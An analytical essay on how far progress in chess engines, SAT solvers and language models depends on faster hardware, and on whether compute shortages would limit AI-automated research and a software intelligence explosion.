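Chess provides a cleaner measure because programs from different periods can play one another. Elo ratings turn the results into a scale on which a player rated 100 points above another should score about 64%. *Measuring hardware overhang*, posted by the user hippke in August 2020, reported an experiment that imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine. (A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but the algorithms are not yet good enough.) Stockfish 8 is a strong program that evaluates positions without a neural network.

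Running at the speed of an ordinary 1994 desktop processor, Stockfish reached a rating of 2850, about the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, ran on a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. By this estimate, modern algorithms gave the same benefit as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power. The advantage was smaller at the speed of 1980s machines, which are too slow for any algorithm to examine many positions. The experiment did not reduce Stockfish's memory, which may have inflated its rating at the speeds of the oldest machines.

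In a July 2021 post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment comparing an old chess engine with a new one. In one match, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old engine needs to beat it. If the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's, then the new algorithm reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. Christiano would attribute the difference between these factors to adaptation to bigger computers.

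*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, also by hippke, reports a match on new hardware in which a modern version of Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. That result is too one-sided to estimate the size of the gap. In a more informative comparison, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster for chess.

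An eightfold gain is three doublings and a 32-fold gain is five, so on this scale hardware supplied three-eighths of the progress. hippke found that the faster hardware closed 189 Elo points of the gap. That was 50% of the gap on an independent rating list but 30% in the Stockfish team's tests, which exaggerate differences because they match versions of the same program. The experiment used only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

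Over longer periods, the split between hardware and algorithms depends even more on the level of play. Judging from similar graphs, a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware appears to matter more at that level. But no practical amount of computing power would bring the old program up to the playing strength of 2015, so algorithms appear to matter more there.

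*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of improvement in several fields, including chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, to computing power. Such percentages for whole fields deserve caution because algorithms and computers improved together, and the figure depends on how the analyst treats gains that needed both. The paper also finds that steady improvement in these fields required exponentially growing computing power. That fits the chess experiments, in which each extra doubling of speed adds fewer Elo points than the last, and it suggests why slower hardware progress would slow improvement.

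### Programs written for their machines

MapleSat19 won the main SAT competition of 2019 and solved the most problems on the 2019 computer in the original experiment. On the 1999 computer it came last among the modern solvers, solving 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its data structures and tuning suited processors with large, fast caches (memory close to the processor), though they had no firm explanation. If they had used it as their only modern solver, the new algorithms would have looked much less useful on old hardware.

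The move from single-core to multicore processors affected solvers in the same way. Koch and colleagues write that an existing program gains almost nothing from extra cores until its developers redesign it. They count such redesigns as algorithmic improvements, which is reasonable for their purposes, but developers would have had little reason to make them if processors had never gained more cores.

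Hardware can also improve in a way that a field can't use. Graphics processors, which carry out many simple calculations at once, were widely available by 2020, but Koch and colleagues knew of no leading linear or integer solver that used them. These processors work best on dense tables of numbers, while the tables in linear and integer problems are almost all zeros. By then, the same chips were standard for training neural networks. A twentyfold increase in computing power could therefore help some researchers a great deal while barely helping others.

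Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that relies on a neural network, scales down to old processors less well than Stockfish 8. In hippke's tests, it reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half the computing power to reach the same rating. One reader of Christiano's post objected that his experiment would miss the main source of recent progress, because such networks could not plausibly be trained on twenty-year-old hardware. The reader thought that in Go, too, the large gains had come from hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods behind both old and new programs were already well known. Christiano replied that he had seen no evidence that neural network research behaves differently from other software research.

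In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy carried out a small version of the experiment by rebuilding a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images no longer existed, so he made substitutes from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

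Karpathy then added methods from the intervening 33 years without enlarging the network. The most effective changes were shifting the training images slightly at random, so that the network didn't memorise them, and switching off some of its units at random during training. With a better measure of error and training procedure, these changes reduced the mistakes from 82 to 32. The new methods needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989.

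He also trained the original network on about seven times as many images. The results form another two-by-two table, this time of methods and data.

| Mistakes on 2,007 digits | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

The new methods alone remove 50 mistakes and the extra data alone removes 28, but together they remove only 58, so either change could have fixed 20 of the mistakes. In this case better methods and more data partly replace each other. This is plausible because several of the modern methods exist to prevent a network from memorising a small set of examples. Algorithms and other inputs can therefore either reinforce each other or partly replace each other, and an experimenter has to measure the interaction for each field.

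The extra data would also have required a faster computer. In Karpathy's run with the old methods and 50,000 images, the network processed about 30 times as many examples as in the original training, which would have taken the 1989 workstation roughly three months. A small vision transformer, a more recent design for recognising images, did worse than the 1989 design at this size. Several other well-known inventions mainly help train much larger networks. Karpathy concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

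### Language models and the missing old hardware

Researchers can test a language model under old conditions without an old machine by training it with as little computing power as people used at the time. But training every important design at every scale would be expensive, so the best-known estimates of algorithmic progress have come from statistics on published models.

The method rests on a formula for a model's error, or loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In simplified form it is

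$$L = L_{\infty} + \frac{K}{\left(C\,e^{\lambda t}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used for training, $t$ is the year, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no model can get below, and $K$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The factor $e^{\lambda t}$ represents better methods, which make each unit of computing power worth more as the years pass. If two models used the same computing power but the later one has a lower loss, a regression (a statistical procedure for fitting such a formula) attributes the difference to $\lambda$.

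Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a more detailed version, with separate terms for a model's size and the amount of its training text. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. Over nine years, the improvement was about 20,000-fold. Their data included 103 models based on the Transformer and 127 others, most of them recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time. The estimate covers only the years up to about 2023.

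The formula assumes that a better method multiplies the value of computing power by the same factor for small and large models. It therefore assumes a particular form of interaction, in the sense used for the SAT experiment, instead of measuring one. Later models were usually also larger, so $t$ and $C$ rose together. If a method helps large models more than small ones, the regression may attribute the growing benefit to the date.

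To see how this can happen, suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as $C^{-p}$ under an old design and as $C^{-q}$ under a new one, with $q$ larger than $p$. The old design then needs $m$ times as much computing power to match the new one, where

$$m \propto C^{\,q/p - 1}.$$

In a hypothetical case where $q/p$ is 1.2 and computing power grows fourfold every year, the new design's advantage grows by 32% a year. After ten years it is 16 times as large, although nobody has changed either design. An analyst who assumed the advantage was a constant factor could mistake this growth for a decade of steady invention.

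In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained modern Transformers and LSTMs, an older and widely used type of recurrent network, at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easier loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated that the gap was about 77-fold at the computing power typical of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

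Other changes behaved as the regression assumes. Switching from an older training procedure to a newer one gave about the same proportional gain at every scale that Gundlach and colleagues tried, and so did the refinements that separate early Transformers from modern ones. So their result is mainly about replacing one design with another. It also depends on power laws fitted to training runs, which become less reliable the further they are extrapolated beyond those runs.

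Published figures for the Transformer's advantage vary widely. Ho and colleagues calculated a factor of 7, or about a fifth of the total gain in logarithmic terms, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 60 from the same work. They also cite another estimate of 20 to 50 at a scale of about $10^{19}$ operations. If the advantage grows with scale, estimates made at different scales should differ, though that may not explain all of the spread. Ho and colleagues warned that their figure could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more computing power productively.

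This evidence weakens the usual reading of the eight-month halving time, which is that researchers could have kept up that pace with any computers. If much of the gain appeared only because models grew, slower hardware would have reduced measured algorithmic progress even if researchers had published the same ideas on the same dates. The LSTM result makes this likely for one very important idea, but it does not establish how much of the 20,000-fold gain also depended on larger models.

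### Finished algorithms and the search for them

All these experiments move finished algorithms between machines or scales. CaDiCaL solved 98 problems on a computer from 1999, but its developers wrote it using the computers of 2019. The experiment measures how well the solver works on the old machine, but it doesn't test whether anyone limited to such machines would have developed it. In the equation for chip research, $C$ stood for the computers researchers use in their work, and the time leap experiment doesn't vary those.

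The SAT results fit two opposite accounts of discovery equally well. If good algorithms come mostly from thinking about the problem, researchers with only 1999 computers could still have written something like CaDiCaL by 2019. If they come mostly from trying thousands of variants, those researchers would have progressed far more slowly. Karpathy's work illustrates the second possibility. He could test a change to the 1989 network in minutes, while LeCun's team would have waited days for each result. But Karpathy already knew which methods had succeeded elsewhere, so he needed far fewer attempts than the people who invented them.

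A finished program may also contain the results of earlier computation. Chess programs can consult endgame tables, which list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. The largest tables that hippke mentions take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 Elo points. Other programs use values learned from huge numbers of games. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge whenever it would have been too expensive to produce in the old program's day. Otherwise, the experiment would give the old machine the results of modern computation as well as the modern algorithm. hippke's comparison of the two Stockfish versions used neither endgame tables nor stored openings, but newer versions of Stockfish include a small neural network that developers trained on modern machines.

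The results on old hardware aren't an upper limit either. If computers had stayed at their 1999 level, solver developers would have spent twenty years adapting their programs to it. They might have produced something better than Glucose, which solved 106 problems on the old machine but was designed for newer ones. Christiano recognised this problem and said he would prefer to use a modern chess program from a team that had kept working on tiny computers, if one existed. Fichte and colleagues decided against an open contest partly because modern developers would probably have tuned their solvers for the old hardware. Such tuning would have distorted their comparison of existing programs, but developers would have done it in a history without faster computers.

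Slower computers would also have changed which problems people tried to solve. Koch and colleagues note that users formulate their problems so that current solvers can handle them, so problems beyond a solver's reach tend not to enter the test collections. With 1999 computers, companies would have posed smaller problems, and researchers would have looked for algorithms that worked well on those.

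The same limits apply to old programs on new machines. Engineers who received sealed computers from the future, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, could at first only run the programs they already had. If SAT researchers in 2001 had received the 2019 computer, zChaff would have solved 71 problems instead of 48 on the first day. The number solved five years later would have depended on how quickly the researchers learned to write programs for the new machine, and could have been anywhere from slightly more than 71 to 190 or more.

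## AI research with less or more computing power

AI companies use computing power to train their models and to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. If computers had been slower, companies would have trained each model with less computing power, and researchers might also have found better methods more slowly. The size of this second effect is disputed. It affects how much a chip shortage would delay AI, and whether AI systems that took over the research could keep speeding it up on a fixed stock of chips.

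### Two assumptions that fit the same past

Suppose the computing power behind the largest models grows fivefold a year, and better software makes each unit of it three times as productive every year. The two combined then grow 15-fold a year. A goal that needs 10,000 times more of the combination is

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln 5 + \ln 3} \approx 3.4$$

years away. Now let computing power grow at half its old rate on a logarithmic scale, which means about 2.2-fold a year. If software keeps improving threefold a year regardless, the goal takes 4.8 years. If software progress slows in proportion, it takes 6.8. The table adds an intermediate assumption, and a case in which computing power stops growing.

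| Yearly growth of computing power | Software progress doesn't depend on it | Half of software progress depends on it | All of software progress depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3.4 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 2.2-fold | 4.8 years | 5.7 years | 6.8 years |
| None | 8.4 years | 16.8 years | Never |

All three assumptions give the same date in the top row, and nearly all experience so far comes from that row, so it does little to show which assumption is right. Research on chips has the same ambiguity, because the engineers' tools improved along with their products.

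These rates are illustrative, but they are close to published ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at METR and several universities, cites estimates of four- to fivefold yearly growth for training computing and about threefold for software. It also cites figures that put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models, and final training runs at only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The rest of that computing went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

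Computing therefore makes up a much larger share of research spending at AI companies than it seems to at Intel, which spends about 2% of its revenue on computing. If spending shares approximate elasticities, as in the simplest economic models, AI research should respond strongly to the supply of computing power. However, the shares reflect only what managers believe experiments are worth.

### A forecast in which everything slows together

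Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if software progress depends entirely on computing power. In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training computing multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve according to Jones's equation for research, with experimental computing as the only input. If training and experimental computing grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the horizon settles at

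$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{computing}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training computing, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that each percent of growth in experimental computing brings. Halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the horizon.

They applied this rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which computing power grows quickly until about 2028 and then more slowly. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period.

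Whitfill and colleagues also checked part of the model against data from two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had trained models of different sizes with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line as training computing power increased about 10,000-fold. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had divided computing power between model size and training text.

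This supports a constant $\gamma$ but doesn't test the disputed step. Algorithms were fixed within each family, so the comparison can't show how experiments affect the discovery of new ones. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is contestable and that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. In an appendix, they add human researchers as another input. The original rule still holds if growth in research staff slows along with growth in computing power, but the delay is shorter if hiring continues at the old pace.

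The recent acceleration of time horizons provides a rough test of the proportional rule. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, and noted that OpenAI's research computing had grown at nearly the same rate. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. Under the rule, growth in computing power should also have risen to about eightfold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows only 3.3-fold a year. This counts somewhat against strict proportionality, although one company's research computing can grow faster than the world's total, and public data on training since 2024 are scarce.

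### What past ideas cost to find

Another approach is to look up how much computing power researchers used to make their discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

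The innovations vary enormously in how much computation they required. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight processors. ZeRO, a method for training one model across many processors, took a negligible number of operations because its inventors didn't have to train a model fully to see that it worked. But it needed nearly 600 times as much hardware as the Transformer experiments. A quarter of the innovations used negligible operations, many of them because they calculate the same result faster.

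Barnett also found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if no researcher could have used more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, a processor that NVIDIA released in 2022. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The count could be wrong in either direction. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, and later teams often use much more computing power to confirm that a method works in large models. Each innovation also builds on earlier ones, which a cap might have prevented. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish many of their methods, so the discoveries that took the most computing power may be missing from the list. But researchers with less computing power would have used it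 more carefully, by running smaller experiments and stopping the unpromising ones sooner.

A more serious limitation is that the count gives every innovation the same weight. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) presented research by a team at the University of Chicago and reported that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and validate. If so, a cap that permits half of the innovations could still prevent much more than half of the progress.

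Innovations are also using more computing. Among those that used a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ operations. A cap that would have blocked few of the early discoveries could block most of the later ones. However, researchers with larger computers may simply have run larger experiments, so the trend doesn't show that later ideas required this much computing.

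A history with less computing power would also have changed which methods were worth finding. Gundlach and colleagues had found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

where $C$ is an AI system's capability, $T$ is its training computing and $A$ is the quality of the available algorithms. If $A$ and $T$ both grow fivefold a year, capability grows 25-fold. But if $T$ stops growing, capability soon stops too, however good the new algorithms are.

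They also give a more optimistic explanation for the same finding. Researchers had little reason to look for methods they couldn't yet run, so they kept finding methods that suited the larger computers they were about to get. With slower computers, they might have looked for improvements to small models instead, and found nearly as many. The record of what researchers found fits either explanation.

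### Whether researchers can replace computing power

If AI systems did the research, labour would become abundant, but chips might not. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises costs raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by $\sigma$ percent. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits output.

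A common formula for research effort with computing power $K$ and labour $L$ is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

if both inputs have equal weight. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, it becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. The table illustrates how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
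|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times | 2 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power. They got $\sigma = 2.58$, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

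They then changed one assumption. Experiments on models of nearly full size need more computing power as models grow, so the relevant input may be the number of these experiments a company can run. With this definition, they estimated $\sigma = -0.10$. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

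The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace staff. But full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

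The data are too weak to decide between the definitions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The results don't depend on the exact fraction, but a change in it over time could distort both of them. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the equation for experiments, which helps to explain why that equation fits so closely. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the wage data come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu interpret the results with caution.

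In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers could set off accelerating progress on fixed hardware if $\sigma$ is above 1 and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they could do so only if a constant number of human researchers could have done the same, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A value of $\sigma$ slightly below 1 could still allow a large acceleration before the limit takes effect. Tom Davidson, who has written several models of AI takeoff, set out the objection from scarce computing power in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With $\rho = -0.2$, or $\sigma$ of about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Davidson also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of this parameter for AI research.

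Computing power per researcher has grown by several orders of magnitude, which is one reason to doubt a very low $\sigma$. If raw computing power and labour were strong complements, the shortage of researchers should have made most of the extra computing power useless long ago. This argument is weaker if the relevant input is full-size experiments, because their number per researcher has changed much less.

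### Returns to software research

Even if AI labour can replace computing power, progress accelerates only if the difficulty of improving software doesn't rise too quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

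Forethought summarises the difference with the returns to software research, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. On fixed hardware, each doubling of software takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For comparison, the record for chips suggests that each doubling takes 14% more research than the last, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 5.

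Forethought estimated $r$ by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research behind it grew. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Logic solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

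In most of these fields, software improved faster than research effort grew, but the estimates are uncertain. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by the 7% growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Forethought advises treating it especially cautiously.

Forethought then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Measures of training efficiency leave out entirely new abilities and some improvements that developers make after training, so Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers had made all this progress while their computing power was growing. It still concluded that accelerating progress was "at least decently likely" in such a world.

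The final range of $r$ includes very different futures. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If $r$ is 0.5, the next three doublings take two, four and eight months, and software improves about 12-fold in the first year before slowing further. If $r$ is 2, the improvement becomes mathematically infinite after 3.4 months.

### Why the returns are hard to measure

Forethought's adjustment for hardware is so uncertain because nobody knows which inputs caused the progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed ways of estimating Jones's equation in the form

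$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

where $I$ is research input and $\theta$ is a constant. The returns $r$ equal $\lambda/\beta$, which under steady growth is the growth rate of technology, $A$, divided by that of research input.

Steady growth is much less informative about $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. If the logarithms of technology and research input have a correlation of $c$, then $n$ observations distinguish the two parameters only about as well as $n(1-c^2)$ independent ones would. For American productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 yearly figures are equivalent to about three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject, at the usual significance level, the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They argue that people who believe research caused the growth need other reasons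 to believe it, not that research is useless.

A high correlation doesn't prevent a good estimate of the ratio $r$, as long as $I$ is the right input. But Erdil and colleagues warn that an analyst who counts only researchers may miss the computing power used in experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. An analyst who counts only researchers would estimate $r$ as $\ln 3/\ln 2$, or about 1.6, which implies that progress should accelerate once AI does the research.

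Suppose instead that research effort is $\sqrt{KL}$ and that experimental computing power grew fivefold a year. With labour doubling each year, effort grew by $\sqrt{2 \times 5}$, or about 3.2-fold a year, so the return to total effort is 0.95. If AI multiplies the labour while computing power stays fixed, only half the return remains, or about 0.48. The same history is therefore compatible with both acceleration and a slowdown.

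Forethought gives several reasons why fixed computing power might be less of an obstacle. One is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. In this example, though, algorithms were already doing this during the years of the record, and the figure of 0.48 includes that effect. Another is that abundant AI labour could catch errors before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Researchers might also learn more from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models with less than a thousandth of its computing power. These gains would come from having far more labour per experiment than any laboratory has had, so the record can't rule them out.

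Measuring the output is also difficult, because the value of an improvement can depend on the size of the model. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on "data and assumptions that are shakier than most people realize" and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. Forethought's later simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes computing power for experiments as a separate input and holds it constant. This makes the model more realistic, but modelers still have to choose how much that input matters.

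### A threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these choices by asking how much each gain in AI capability raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the index. The figure of 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its effective computing power grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). They count staff and computing power together as research effort and assume that it triples each year, as software efficiency does, so $r$ is 1. The threshold is then $1/6.5$, or about 15% more research effort per point.

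To see how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers, in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and research effort rises less than engineers' productivity because research also needs computing power. Both corrections would lower the 9%. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and they think the effect of each additional point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

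The comparison depends heavily on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, some covering only pretraining and others covering every stage of making a model. The table shows the threshold recalculated for different rates, with their other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in software | Returns to research ($r$) | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
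| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, the 9% would be above the threshold, so the conclusion that AI is not yet accelerating itself isn't secure. An error in the estimated growth of research effort could move the threshold the other way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If this increase made total research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, $r$ would be lower. Cunningham and colleagues left this increase out of their estimate because they didn't know how much of the research budget this computing represents.

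Scarce computing power affects this calculation through $\varepsilon$. If researchers are already waiting for experiments to finish, a more capable AI will add little to their progress, and $\varepsilon$ will fall. A past average can't show when that would begin. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) divides AI improvement into efficiency, which gives more AI research per unit of computing power, and capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. It explicitly leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so its conditions cover when AI can replace human researchers, but not whether there would be enough chips for the research.

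### Experiments that could separate the models

Cunningham and colleagues list one existing estimate of how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, by Whitfill and Wu, and call it inconclusive. The estimate relies on price changes that happened while models, budgets and methods were also changing. Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company randomly assign amounts of labour and computing power to its teams. Otherwise, managers could give the most computing power to the most promising projects, which would make computing power look more useful than it is.

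Some teams would get twice the labour, others twice the computing power, and others twice as much of both. The third group is necessary because its teams may duplicate some of their own work, in which case doubling both inputs would produce less than twice the progress. Without this group, a company could mistake that loss for a shortage of one input.

Even a well-run experiment of this size might not show how severe a bottleneck computing power is. In the earlier table, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if computing power is a severe bottleneck and by 47% if it is easy to replace. Research output varies so much between teams that few companies could measure that difference. Larger changes would be more informative. If a team's computing power fell to 1% of its usual level, its research effort would fall to 35% with $\sigma$ at 2.58, to 10% with $\sigma$ at 1, and to 2% with $\sigma$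 at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI systems in place of additional human researchers, which would be cheaper and could make a hundredfold increase in labour practical.

The teams would have to be fairly isolated, because a team with little computing power could otherwise use other teams' results. Someone would also have to test the teams' discoveries in large models, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. If the computing power used for those tests didn't count towards the teams' allocations, teams with little computing power would look more productive than they were. The trial should also last long enough for researchers to change their habits, because in the first weeks after a cut they would still be pursuing projects planned for more computing power.

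The cheapest proposal is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers know their own projects well, but most would be guessing about conditions they have never experienced. Since the competing models predict such similar results for a doubling, the survey should also cover hundredfold changes.

A sudden shortage of chips could serve as a natural experiment if its cause were unrelated to AI research, such as an accident at a factory. A shortage caused by a boom in AI is much less useful, because companies are also hiring and raising money during a boom. Companies can also protect their research by taking computing power away from customers, so an analyst would need to know how much the researchers lost. If every laboratory lost computing power at the same time, the analyst would have no unaffected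 group for comparison. A short interruption might have no visible effect, since months can pass between an experiment and the release of a model that uses its results.

Export controls last longer and affect some countries more than others. Barnett inferred from his count of innovations that American controls on AI chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because their existing hardware was probably sufficient. He based this prediction on the computing power that past discoveries had required and did not compare laboratories before and after the controls. Such a comparison would have to allow for chips that companies bought in advance, computing power they rented abroad, and extra support from their governments.

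A test would also have to separate what a restricted laboratory invented from what it adopted. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five, and he suspects that even this share is too high because developers tend to cite their own work. A company can keep improving its models under export controls by using methods that others discovered with more computing power. The number and value of new methods from restricted laboratories would therefore be a better measure than improvements in their models. If computing power limits discovery, both should decline relative to those from unrestricted laboratories, most of all for methods that need a lot of computing power to test. If researchers can adapt, restricted laboratories should shift towards methods that need less computing power to test, without falling behind in the total improvement they achieve.
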